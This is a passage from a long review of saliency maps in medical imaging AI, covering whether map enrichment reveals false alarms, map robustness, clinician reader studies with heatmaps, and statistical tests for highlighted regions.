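| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 679 (49%) | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
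| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 1,502 (63%) | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

Enrichment is close to chance in five of the six rows. For both networks at every hospital, the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment to the detector. LIME and SHAP maps did no better on the transformer, where Grad-CAM works poorly. Grad-CAM passed the model-randomization test on both networks, so maps that fail this test can't explain the result.

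The NIH labels are a weak point, since software extracted them from written radiology reports and some "false" alarms are probably real findings that the labels missed. The effect of such errors is easy to estimate. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the flags counted as wrong are in fact right and have the same enrichment as other right flags. If the true separation is $A$, the measured value will be

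$$(1-q)\,A + 0.5\,q$$

With $A = 0.60$ and $q = 0.3$, this gives 0.57. Errors of this kind move the value towards 0.5 but not past it, so they can't lower a useful relation to the 0.484 that DenseNet-121 got at NIH. The margin was tested against the same labels and still reached 0.646. At the other two hospitals, panels of three or five radiologists had agreed on the labels.

### Why the relation reversed in Hanoi

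The exception in the table is DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where correct flags tended to have more colour on the chest, but adding enrichment to the detector still made it worse. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong, given the same confidence, so the detector had learned to treat such maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, the relationship was reversed. The reversal also appeared with LIME and SHAP, so it isn't specific to Grad-CAM. When the researchers refitted the detector with labels from Hanoi, the weight on enrichment changed from −0.07 to +0.35, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

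Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Enrichment differs between findings because their positions differ. At NIH its median was 1.94 for an enlarged heart and 1.44 for infiltration, a vague term for hazy areas in the lung. Suppose a network flags each of these equally often, and that enrichment depends only on the finding. If 30% of the heart flags and 40% of the infiltration flags are right at one hospital, enrichment separates right from wrong with a value of 0.45. If the rates at another hospital are 60% and 30%, the value is 0.65. For any single finding it would be 0.5 at both hospitals. (The rates are invented.)

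The real data fit this pattern. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration 195 times, but only 58 radiographs had it, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong, and their enrichment was low. When Chapagai and colleagues analyzed each finding separately, the median value was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. A hospital that tested its maps on all findings together could therefore conclude that good-looking maps indicate correct answers, when they only indicate which finding the network flagged, which is already shown on the screen.

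The saliency maps carried some information about missed findings. When DenseNet-121 missed a finding, its colour for that finding tended to be more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was absent. The network had picked up some evidence, but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin already captures most of this information. Adding enrichment improved the detection of misses by 0.02 to 0.05 in three cases, but only after the researchers refitted the detector with labels from the new hospital. A display that draws maps only for flagged findings would not show clinicians these maps.

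### Why a false alarm gets a convincing map

For many convolutional networks, the map and the score are the same numbers arranged in different ways. DenseNet-121 ends in a grid of 10 by 10 cells, on which it records the strength of 1,024 learned patterns. Let $A_k(u,v)$ be the strength of pattern $k$ in a cell, $H$ and $W$ the height and width of the grid, $w_{kc}$ the weight of the pattern for class $c$, and $b_c$ a constant called the bias. The score is a weighted sum of the patterns' averages over the grid:

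$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)$$

Since the class activation map is $M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v)$, adding up its cells gives

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

Zhou and colleagues noted this relation when they introduced these maps, and Chapagai and colleagues work out what it implies for checking errors. If a class has a bias of −1 and a patient has a score of 2 (a probability of 88%), the map's 100 cells must add up to 300, an average of 3 per cell, whether or not the patient has the disease. In this type of network, Grad-CAM produces the same map, up to a constant factor, with the negative cells set to zero, so apart from that factor, its total is at least as high.

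A false alarm with a high score always comes with a strong saliency map. A clinician who sees both might think the map independently confirms the score, but the map adds no evidence beyond what the score already reflects.

The highlighting for a false alarm falls mostly on the chest, although the identity fixes only its total, not its location. Suppose the network mistakes the crossing of a rib and a blood vessel for a nodule. Patterns it learned from real nodules raise the score at that crossing, which is inside the lung, where real nodules also occur. The map correctly shows the source of the mistake, which is a plausible place for a nodule. DenseNet-121's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both right and wrong flags at all three hospitals, and fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1.

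The location of a highlight could show that the network relied on something outside the body, such as a letter in the corner of the film. But the map can still mislead, because each cell of the final grid draws on a much larger part of the image than the square it colours. For example, a cell over the lung can respond to something at the edge of the picture.

The identity doesn't hold for the transformer, which has no such averaging step. The transformer's maps were just as poor at revealing errors, so the identity can't be the whole explanation. Enrichment was also nearly unrelated to the margin among flags, so it could have added information about errors, but it contained little.

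### Small changes to the image

Two nearly identical images of one patient should give nearly identical maps if the network gives the same answer to both. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, using ten saliency methods and eight networks on skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest radiographs. They compared the maps before and after a change to the image, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for those with nothing in common.

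The harshest test used the change that most reduces the scores of the highest-scoring pixels without altering the diagnosis, calculated separately for each of 100 images per method. No pixel could change by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels, which is too little to see. On the chest radiographs, the similarity fell to between 0.29 and 0.38 for the plain gradient in the four convolutional networks, and to between 0.35 and 0.42 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. For SmoothGrad, it stayed between 0.64 and 0.93. Ordinary noise is very unlikely to produce such a change, so these numbers describe the worst case, such as a deliberate attack, rather than the variation between two routine scans.

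To test more ordinary disturbances, the researchers lowered the contrast of the skin photographs, compressed them as JPEG files or added speckle noise. The table gives the range across the four convolutional networks, which had accuracies of 0.91 to 0.93 on the original photographs.

| Disturbance | Accuracy | Similarity of Grad-CAM maps | Similarity of SmoothGrad maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 0.90–0.93 | 0.60–0.92 | 0.60–0.82 |
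| JPEG compression | 0.73–0.83 | 0.45–0.71 | 0.61–0.82 |
| Speckle noise | 0.72–0.75 | 0.38–0.68 | 0.58–0.81 |

Repetto and colleagues have weaker evidence than they suggest for their conclusion that natural noise can alter maps a lot even when the predictions don't change. Compression and speckle noise lowered the networks' accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, so many predictions did change, and a map ought to change when the prediction does. Lower contrast didn't affect accuracy, but the Grad-CAM maps of three networks stayed fairly similar (0.86 to 0.92). Only the fourth network, with a similarity of 0.60, clearly supports the conclusion.

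SmoothGrad's numbers are also odd because they hardly depend on the disturbance. On the same photographs, the deliberate attack gave nearly the same range, 0.62 to 0.84. Because SmoothGrad relies on random noise, two runs on the same photograph may differ by about this much even without a disturbance. If so, the disturbances had almost no effect on its maps, even when the network began to make mistakes, and a clinician may not want maps that stay stable in that situation.

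In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest radiographs so that the AUROC of a commercial prototype dropped by 8.6% while its saliency maps stayed the same. Experts who tried to pick out the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. Someone who monitored such a system by looking at its maps would have seen no sign that it had become less accurate.

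### Retrained networks

Agreement between the maps of retrained networks was only moderate in the ECG audits, and it can be lower still in images. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, trained 20 networks to recognise glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. They trained five networks of each of four designs, and any two of the same design shared about three quarters of their training images. They divided each photograph into six sectors of the optic disc and the background, and correlated the shares of the highlighted region that fell in each sector.

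For two of the four designs, the typical correlation between the saliency maps of sister networks was between 0 and 0.25. For the other two it was higher, and in some cases exceeded 0.5. Between networks of different designs it averaged about 0.125. The maps of a trained network and one with random weights had correlations of up to about 0.25 in absolute value. With the first two designs, a doctor who compared the maps of two sister networks would therefore often see little more agreement than between those of a trained network and a random one.

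As with the ECG networks, disagreement doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, as Sigut and colleagues also note. They had only 591 images for training and validation, which makes chance patterns more likely. According to their summary, Arun and colleagues found that maps agreed less between different designs than between copies of one design, for every method tested.

The choice of network also affects how often the maps are right. Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, trained networks to detect foreign objects, such as buttons and clips, on chest radiographs. They repeated the training three times for each of two designs. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.545 with one design and 0.771 with the other, although it varied by only about 0.02 or less between repetitions. NormGrad, the method they recommend, reached about 0.85 with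 both. On heart MRI, however, one version of NormGrad scored 0.497 with one design and 0.778 with the other. (A steady hit rate doesn't mean that the maps themselves are steady, because the hits could be on different patients each time.)

In the same study, slightly blurring the displayed map raised the hit rate of gradient times input on the chest radiographs from 0.162 to 0.670, even though the network and the image were the same. The blur moved the map's highest value from an isolated pixel to a cluster of pixels with fairly high values.

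### Looking at the map to spot an error

A clinician who checks a saliency map can accept an incorrect flag because the map highlights a plausible area, or reject a correct one because it doesn't.

Chapagai and colleagues' data give an idea of how much the first kind of check helps. In Hanoi, 57% of all DenseNet-121's flags were wrong, compared with 50% of the half with the highest enrichment. At NIH, the same selection raised the share of wrong flags from 63.6% to 64.8%. Keeping the half the network was most confident about would have lowered the share in Hanoi to 42% without requiring a saliency map.

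Dismissing a flag because its saliency map peaks in the wrong place can mean rejecting a correct finding. Among findings at Stanford that DenseNet-121 had correctly flagged, the hottest pixel lay outside the radiologist's outline 31% of the time, so a clinician who applied this check to every flag would have dismissed that share of the correct ones. With the transformer's Grad-CAM maps, she would have dismissed 85%.

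A radiologist can examine the highlighted spot and judge whether there is a nodule, as well as measure how much colour falls on the chest. But then she is reading the radiograph herself and using the map only to decide where to look first. Chapagai and colleagues tested no readers and only one way of summarising a map, so their results don't rule out that an expert could detect errors from finer details, such as the shape of the highlight or disagreement between several methods. They are evidence against the simpler belief that errors can be recognised by colour in the wrong place.

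In 2022, Saporta's team said that saliency maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions (Ridley, *Solving the 'black box'*). More accurate maps may not solve the problem of false alarms, although "not yet" suggests they would. If a network mistakes the crossing of a rib and a vessel for a nodule, a perfectly faithful map would mark that crossing exactly, and a reader who took it for a nodule would repeat the network's mistake.

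## Experiments with clinicians who were shown saliency maps

A clinician who is shown a saliency map can make two mistakes. She may accept a wrong model output even though the map could have helped her notice the error, or she may see disease in healthy tissue that the map highlights. People who recommend maps mostly hope to prevent the first mistake, but the main danger of false highlights is that they could lead to the second. Few experiments measure the two separately.

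To measure the effect of a saliency map, researchers have to compare readers who see the model's output and the map with readers who see only the output. Suppose that readers diagnose 75% of cases correctly on their own, 82% with the output, and 81% with the output and the map (these numbers are invented). A researcher who compares 81% with 75% will report a gain of six percentage points from "explainable AI", although adding the map lowered accuracy by one point.

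### Rejecting a wrong output

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a randomized experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They received nine cases of acute respiratory failure, each with the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

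The clinicians assessed two of the cases without any AI output, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Six other cases came with a model's ratings for the three diagnoses. Three of these used a standard model, and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the ratings alone or with a heatmap of the radiograph. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

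| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings and map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the maps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (the rounded figures in the table differ by 2.2). The confidence interval for this recovery is −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have lowered accuracy slightly further or restored more than half of what was lost. They did not restore all of it, since even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians who saw the maps were 4.9 points less accurate than at baseline.

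The failure is striking because these maps did show what was wrong. They highlighted irrelevant parts of the radiograph, such as low-density bone in patients over 80, from which a model can tell that a patient is old. A clinician who recognized this could have concluded that the model was judging the patient's age rather than the lungs. If anything, the experiment was an easier test of the maps than ordinary use, where clinicians would often lack this hint because maps for incorrect flags look as plausible as maps for correct ones.

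Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the map and what it is supposed to communicate. Anatomy may add to the difficulty, because the ribs overlap the lungs on a frontal radiograph, and a soft-edged patch of colour on a rib can look like a patch on the lung behind it. The participants were also not radiologists, who might notice more quickly that a map for pneumonia should not highlight bone.

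Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. For comparison, they cite an experiment outside this set, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps did not make the radiologists less reliant on incorrect AI suggestions, even when numerical attributes were added. The experimenters had designed these explanations by hand, so the faults of saliency methods can't account for the result.

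Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's suggestion replace one's own search for evidence. A saliency map can expose a wrong output only if the clinician examines the map critically, and she has little reason to do so if she already believes the output. Consistent with this, physicians in an eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite paid no more attention to saliency maps when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

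### Seeing a finding that is not there

The best evidence on imagined findings comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 retinal photographs on a five-step scale that starts at "no retinopathy". They worked without help, with a chart of a deep learning model's predictions for the grades, or with both this chart and a saliency map made by integrated gradients.

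Seeing the predictions and the map together made the ophthalmologists' grading more accurate for patients with retinopathy but less accurate (P = 0.006) for patients without it. Since "no retinopathy" is the lowest grade, the lower accuracy means they diagnosed retinopathy more often in eyes that didn't have it.

The effect is smaller if one asks only about disease that is at least moderate:

| Condition | Sensitivity (95% CI) | Specificity (95% CI) |
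|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% (72.3 to 86.5) | 96.6% (95.9 to 97.4) |
| Predictions | 87.5% (85.1 to 89.9) | 96.1% (95.5 to 96.7) |
| Predictions and map | 88.7% (84.9 to 92.5) | 95.5% (94.8 to 96.1) |

Sayres and colleagues report no drop in specificity to match the gain in sensitivity. That is fair for AI assistance as a whole, but the effect of the map alone looks different. In a hypothetical screening of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have at least moderate retinopathy, adding the map to the predictions would find about one more case and raise about five more false alarms. Either difference could be due to chance.

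Many of the wrong grades in healthy eyes were probably only one step too high. A grade of mild retinopathy requires only microaneurysms, which look like tiny red dots, and a coloured patch over a speck on the photograph might lead a clinician to mistake the speck for one. Patients with this diagnosis are usually monitored but not treated, so the harm would be limited.

These results don't prove that the colour caused the error. Accuracy was lower than in unaided reading, but the ophthalmologists who saw the map also saw the predictions. Some may have followed a prediction that was too high, and the map may only have made it more convincing. Separating these explanations would require asking readers to mark the lesion they believe they see, then checking how often the mark falls on a false highlight.

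*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier analysis by the same research group, involved nine ophthalmologists. For patients with retinopathy, 47.5% of their grades were correct unaided, 56.9% with the model's predictions, and 61.5% with both the predictions and the map. For most cases the map added nothing to the predictions. It helped when the image quality was low, when the model was uncertain about an eye with disease, and when the photograph showed features that readers often missed, such as scars from earlier laser treatment.

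Saliency maps may help most on poor-quality images, but those are also the images where they are most likely to highlight chance patterns and artifacts. A highlight helps the reader notice a lesion if there is one, but otherwise draws her attention to an ambiguous spot. A study that includes mostly patients with disease will therefore tend to make maps look better than they would in screening, where most people are healthy.

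### Heatmaps, boxes and written reports

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) compared heatmaps with other ways of explaining a diagnosis on medical images, mostly chest radiographs. Participants judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each format. The formats were a heatmap, a box around the suspicious area, a written report, a chatbot conversation, four combinations of these, and no explanation. Across the formats, half of the participants trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. The combination of a box and a report got the best ratings, but 32% of the diagnoses made with it were false and 20% were partly false.

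This seems to be direct evidence against heatmaps, but it is weak because there were only 33 participants, of whom 15% were students and 12% specialized in radiology. With 33 answers, a share of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from about 33% to 67%, so modest differences between formats could easily be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that each format came with only one incorrect AI diagnosis. If the incorrect case shown with the heatmap happened to be hard, many clinicians would have misdiagnosed it with any explanation. A fairer design would rotate the images through the formats, so that some clinicians see each image with a heatmap and others see it with a box or a report. Also, half of the AI diagnoses were wrong, which is more than most clinicians would tolerate in a product.

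On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the heatmaps lower than no explanation, both for understandability (2.73 compared with 3.24) and for speed (2.06 compared with 2.64). A reader who finds a heatmap confusing may have only the diagnosis printed above it to go on. A written report, unlike a heatmap, contains statements that she can check. In one of Wagner and Schlippe's examples, the AI diagnosis is atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), but the report below it describes a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), a contradiction that an attentive reader can notice.

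### A gain of 4.7 points on chest radiographs

The most favourable result for saliency maps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked radiologists whether chest radiographs showed at least one lung lesion. All the radiologists saw a score from 0 to 100 and were told that a score below 90 meant the AI suspected a lesion. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, and performed 4.7 percentage points better than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

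The design is better than most because the comparison isolates the effect of the map and the researchers registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance. The 5,650 assessments of 50 images correspond to 113 radiologists. In a parallel experiment, factory workers looking for defects on circuit boards gained 7.7 points. The agreement between two such different groups makes a chance result less likely.

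However, the test set had only 50 radiographs, and the model made only five errors on it, two missed lesions and three false alarms. Seven of the radiographs had a lesion, and the model detected five of these (71.4%). Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of clear images it classified correctly, was 82.2%, so it must have been right on 40 of the 43 clear images (93%).

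If the 4.7-point gain is also in balanced accuracy, the measure used in the exclusion rules, each additional lesion found adds 7.1 points and each additional clear image correctly read as clear adds 1.2. The whole gain could then come from every three radiologists finding two more lesions between them, or from each radiologist raising about four fewer false alarms. The overall figure doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities, and the difference is essential for judging the danger of false highlights.

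A map that merely increased trust in the model could also raise accuracy under these conditions, because 45 of the 50 outputs were right. Let $p$ be the share of right outputs, $g$ the change in readers' accuracy on those cases, and $h$ the change on cases with wrong outputs. The overall change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = p\,g + (1-p)\,h$$

Suppose that more trust raises accuracy by 5 points when the output is right and lowers it by 10 points when it is wrong. With $p = 0.9$, the map improves accuracy by 3.5 points. But among the findings that DenseNet-121 flagged in Hanoi, only 43% were right, and the same map would lower accuracy there by about three and a half points. (Only the 43% is real.)

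Senoner and colleagues have evidence against this explanation. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes their finding that experts with heatmaps were more likely to follow correct predictions and also more likely to overrule wrong ones. For the radiologists, though, the evidence on overruling comes from only five images. Adding more radiologists would make the result for those images more precise, but wouldn't show whether it holds for other images.

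The task may also have suited saliency maps particularly well. Lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook, and the radiologists had at most 35 minutes for 50 images, an average of 42 seconds each. A map helps in this situation because a radiologist can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a lesion. With the biased models in Michigan, clinicians instead had to infer from the position of the colour that the model's prediction had a poor basis.

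Despite their apparent disagreement, both experiments are compatible with a modest benefit from saliency maps. In Michigan the maps were associated with slightly higher accuracy for both kinds of model, by 1.5 and 2.3 points, and the interval around the second figure includes the 4.7-point gain that Senoner and colleagues found. But the harm from a biased model was more than twice as large as that gain.

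### Sleep recordings

EEG readers face a similar task when they score arousals, brief interruptions of sleep that help to diagnose sleep apnoea and other disorders. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professional scorers each marked arousals in about twelve hours of overnight recordings. They worked unaided, with the AI's marks alone ("black box"), or with a version that explained each mark ("white box"). Scorers had the AI's help either from the start or only after making their own marks, as a quality check.

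In the quality check, median performance in identifying arousals was about 30% better with the white box than with the black box. Kraft and colleagues had set the AI to avoid missing arousals, even if that meant more false alarms, so the scorers often had to decide whether the AI had marked a real arousal. An explanation ought to help with that kind of decision. The scorers could also compare the AI's marks with their own, which may have kept them from simply accepting its suggestions.

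The improvement can't be attributed to the saliency map alone, because the white box also showed the AI's confidence and the threshold for marking an arousal. A scorer who saw confidence barely above the threshold had good reason to doubt the mark without looking at the map. On chest radiographs, this margin was more informative than the map, and the same could be true here. Testing this would require a third version that showed the confidence but not the map.

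Scorers at different sleep laboratories often disagree about arousals, which also complicates the comparison. Scorers with AI outperformed unaided scorers when Kraft and colleagues compared both groups with the clinical standard on which they had trained the AI. But a scorer who follows the AI will move closer to that standard even if another laboratory would have marked the recording differently. The team therefore also used a second reference, a consensus of several scorers.

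The maps, made with DeepLift, showed a minute of signal around each suspected arousal for the ten most important channels. They included only positive scores above a threshold, which simplifies the picture but can hide the informative channel, as in the two-electrode example from the theory section. A highlight on a muscle or eye channel is not necessarily false. In REM sleep, for example, the scoring rules require a rise in chin muscle activity for an arousal.

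Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none. Most preferred assistance from the start, which was faster, although using the white box for quality checks had given better results. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues wanted studies to settle whether a map helps cardiologists, but none of the reader studies discussed here measured diagnostic accuracy on ECGs, so the question remains open.

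### What the reviews count as success

In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) found 82 studies in which people in healthcare evaluated explanations, counting only those that used a real model and met their other criteria. The review by Ud Din and colleagues covers only imaging. Of its 34 studies that explicitly measured clinical decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six mixed results, four no change and one a deterioration.

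These counts include comparisons with unaided clinicians, so some of the benefit comes from the AI's predictions. In one study that the review lists as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The increase after the map was added was not statistically significant, and the neurosurgeons were by then looking at each scan for the third time.

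The neurosurgeons' results also give a rare indication of how often a map changes a diagnosis. Of the changes that the maps prompted, 31% were incorrect. The net gain of 0.8 percentage points over 875 readings amounts to seven diagnoses. If each change turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one or the reverse, that gain would require about 18 changes, five or six of them for the worse. By this rough estimate, the maps changed about 2% of the diagnoses and made about 0.6% of them wrong. Nobody knows how many of the harmful changes were due to false highlights.

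*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, covers imaging along with other clinical tasks. Of its 87 comparisons between clinicians with and without AI, 76 favored using AI, but explanations and displays of uncertainty had both positive and negative effects. So when clinicians do better with an AI product that includes a saliency map, that is poor evidence that the map itself helped.

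Results are much less favourable in studies that test specifically for automation bias. Only six of the 51 imaging studies did so explicitly, and just two of those reported that explanations made clinicians' readings safer. In one, clinicians saw similar cases before making a decision, and in the other they saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. Neither relied on an ordinary saliency map. The groups were small, with 16 and 10 participants.

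In one study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the AI display grew from a simple output to maps of the tumour's location and then to more detailed maps with confidence scores. In another study, ten clinicians followed the AI's prediction 86% of the time. Ud Din and colleagues describe this figure once as compliance on deliberately misclassified cases and once as compliance with AI predictions in general. General compliance at that rate would be unremarkable if most of the predictions were right.

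Small samples are a problem throughout, with a median of ten clinicians per study, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. No study in the review had more than 118 participants, so the review can't include the Michigan experiment, which had 457, even though that experiment fits the basic description of clinicians using explanations of medical images. This omission is a reason for caution about the review's remark that the field lacks randomized trials.

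Clinicians' opinions are easier to collect than data on their diagnostic errors, but they are a poor substitute. In 24 of 33 studies, explanations increased trust or confidence, which is desirable only if the output is trustworthy. Another study in the review tested 27 ophthalmologists on what AI displays meant and found that they often understood less than they thought. Unfavourable opinions can still reveal a problem. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists assessed maps of muscle MRIs and found shortcomings in anatomical precision and clinical usefulness, even though the network classified the images accurately.

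Kraft and colleagues' summary of the literature suggests that readers may not notice how an explanation affects them. It cites an experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to AI advice when the explanation pointed to features of the image than when it used typical examples, but were largely unaware of this influence. Greater receptiveness helps when the advice is right, but it is also an expected sign of automation bias.

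Researchers gave 45 physicians in one emergency department AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps during routine reading of chest radiographs for COVID-19. The physicians did not change their diagnoses, so the maps may have caused almost no diagnostic errors and prevented almost none.

### Should medicine use post-hoc explanations?

Saliency maps of this kind are post-hoc explanations, computed by a separate procedure for a model that was not designed to be understandable. Researchers disagree about whether clinicians should see such explanations at all. In a well-known 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ghassemi and colleagues argued against relying on them. Hatherley and colleagues summarize this argument and those of other critics, then defend post-hoc explanations.

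Ghassemi and colleagues argue that explaining a model's diagnosis doesn't justify it. A saliency map may correctly show that a model diagnosed pneumonia because of a shadow in the left lung, but the clinician still has to decide whether the shadow is pneumonia. If the map makes her feel that somebody has already checked, she may be worse off than with the model's output alone.

Other critics object that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model itself. She also pointed out that a saliency map shows which parts of the input a network uses but not how it uses them.

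Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts also give reasons that differ from how they reached a judgment, and doctors rely on those reasons anyway. Scientists likewise learn from idealized models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Their main evidence that maps can improve diagnosis is Senoner's experiment with radiologists.

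The experiments support parts of both positions. Senoner's result contradicts the claim that an approximate explanation can't help a clinician, but the Michigan result contradicts the idea that an explanation will let clinicians recognise a bad model. Hatherley and colleagues do not discuss the Michigan result, and their claim that maps help readers tell right outputs from wrong ones depends heavily on an experiment with five wrong outputs on radiographs.

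Fidelity to the model, the subject of much of the philosophical dispute, doesn't seem to determine whether a map helps. In the Michigan experiment, the maps showed that the model was relying on a bad reason, and clinicians were still misled. Yet a map that is only roughly right about the model can direct a radiologist to a lesion she would have missed. Whether she can check the highlighted spot by eye seems to matter more. That is possible with a lung lesion but not with a subtle ECG pattern that no cardiologist can recognise.

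If saliency maps help clinicians because they point to lesions, the evidence supports pointing to lesions, but not using saliency maps in particular to do it. Arun, Gaw and colleagues recommended locating lesions with a network trained on outlined abnormalities, and Wagner and Schlippe's participants preferred a box to a heatmap. A network trained on outlines can also mark healthy tissue, but developers can measure how often it does so by comparing its marks with the outlines.

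The comparison with human explanations is also limited because a radiologist can't question a saliency map. She can ask a colleague why a spot is worrying, and over the years she learns how often that colleague is wrong. A display that rescales every map to its own maximum will highlight something on almost every scan, so a highlight alone is weak evidence of a problem.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can encourage overreliance, and they suggest remedies such as making clinicians wait 30 seconds or commit to their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. The sleep study offers some support for committing first, since scorers counted arousals more accurately when they used the AI only to check scoring they had already finished. But committing first doesn't protect a clinician against a false highlight if she revises her diagnosis after seeing the map.

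### No trial of checked maps

None of the experiments described here randomly assigned readers to maps that had passed a statistical test or to maps that had not, and Ud Din and colleagues report no such experiment in their review. Their search ended in November 2025 and left out ECG and EEG, so they may have missed one. These data do not show how many diagnostic errors testing the maps would prevent.

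The results so far suggest that removing false highlights could reduce overdiagnosis in healthy eyes, if the colour was part of the cause. It would do less for clinicians who trust a biased model, because they followed its ratings even without a map. However, if the software leaves a scan blank because no region passed the test, a reader may take the blank map for an all-clear, even though the test can miss a real lesion.

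## Statistical tests for a highlighted region

If each pixel in a 64 by 64 image containing only random noise is tested at the 5% level for being unusually bright or dark, about 205 of the 4,096 pixels will be significant. Saliency maps have the same problem because the software scores every part of the image and then displays the highest-scoring parts. If neighbouring pixels share some of their noise, as they do in most scans, the expected number of false positives is still about 205, but they form patches, which a reader can more easily mistake for a lesion.

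Every significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which defines what it means to have nothing to find. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A clinician would like to test the null hypothesis that the highlighted part of this patient's scan is unrelated to the disease. The available tests use null hypotheses that are easier to test, and most of what they miss is due to this difference.

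### Correcting for thousands of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. A pixel then needs a p-value below 0.000012, or a deviation of about 4.4 standard deviations, and the probability of any false positive in the image is at most 5%. The correction also makes real lesions harder to detect. If a lesion makes each of its pixels brighter by three standard deviations, fewer than one in ten of them will pass.

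Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false ones among all the pixels declared significant, instead of the probability of a single mistake. In the usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, one sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and declares the first $k$ significant, where $q$ is the share one is willing to accept. Suppose there are ten regions, five of them with p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, and the rest with values above 0.2. With $q$ at 5%, the limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so four regions are significant. Bonferroni has a limit of 0.005 for all ten and accepts only two.

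The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. For any other dependence, one has to divide $q$ by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$, which is about 8.9 for 4,096 pixels.

Counting pixels can also make the result look better than it is. If the procedure finds all 200 pixels of a lesion, a false discovery rate of 5% allows about ten false pixels. If those ten are all together in another part of the scan, the clinician would see two highlighted regions, one of them false.

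### Shuffling the patients

A permutation test needs no assumptions about how neighbouring pixels or electrodes depend on each other. Suppose researchers have maps from 20 patients and 20 healthy people. They compare the groups at every pixel, keep the pixels where the difference exceeds a threshold, join neighbouring ones into clusters and record the size of the largest cluster. Then they repeat the procedure 999 times, each time randomly shuffling the labels "patient" and "healthy" among the 40 maps. If the largest cluster in the real data has 45 pixels, and 19 of the shuffles produce a cluster at least that large, the p-value is $(19+1)/(999+1) = 0.02$.

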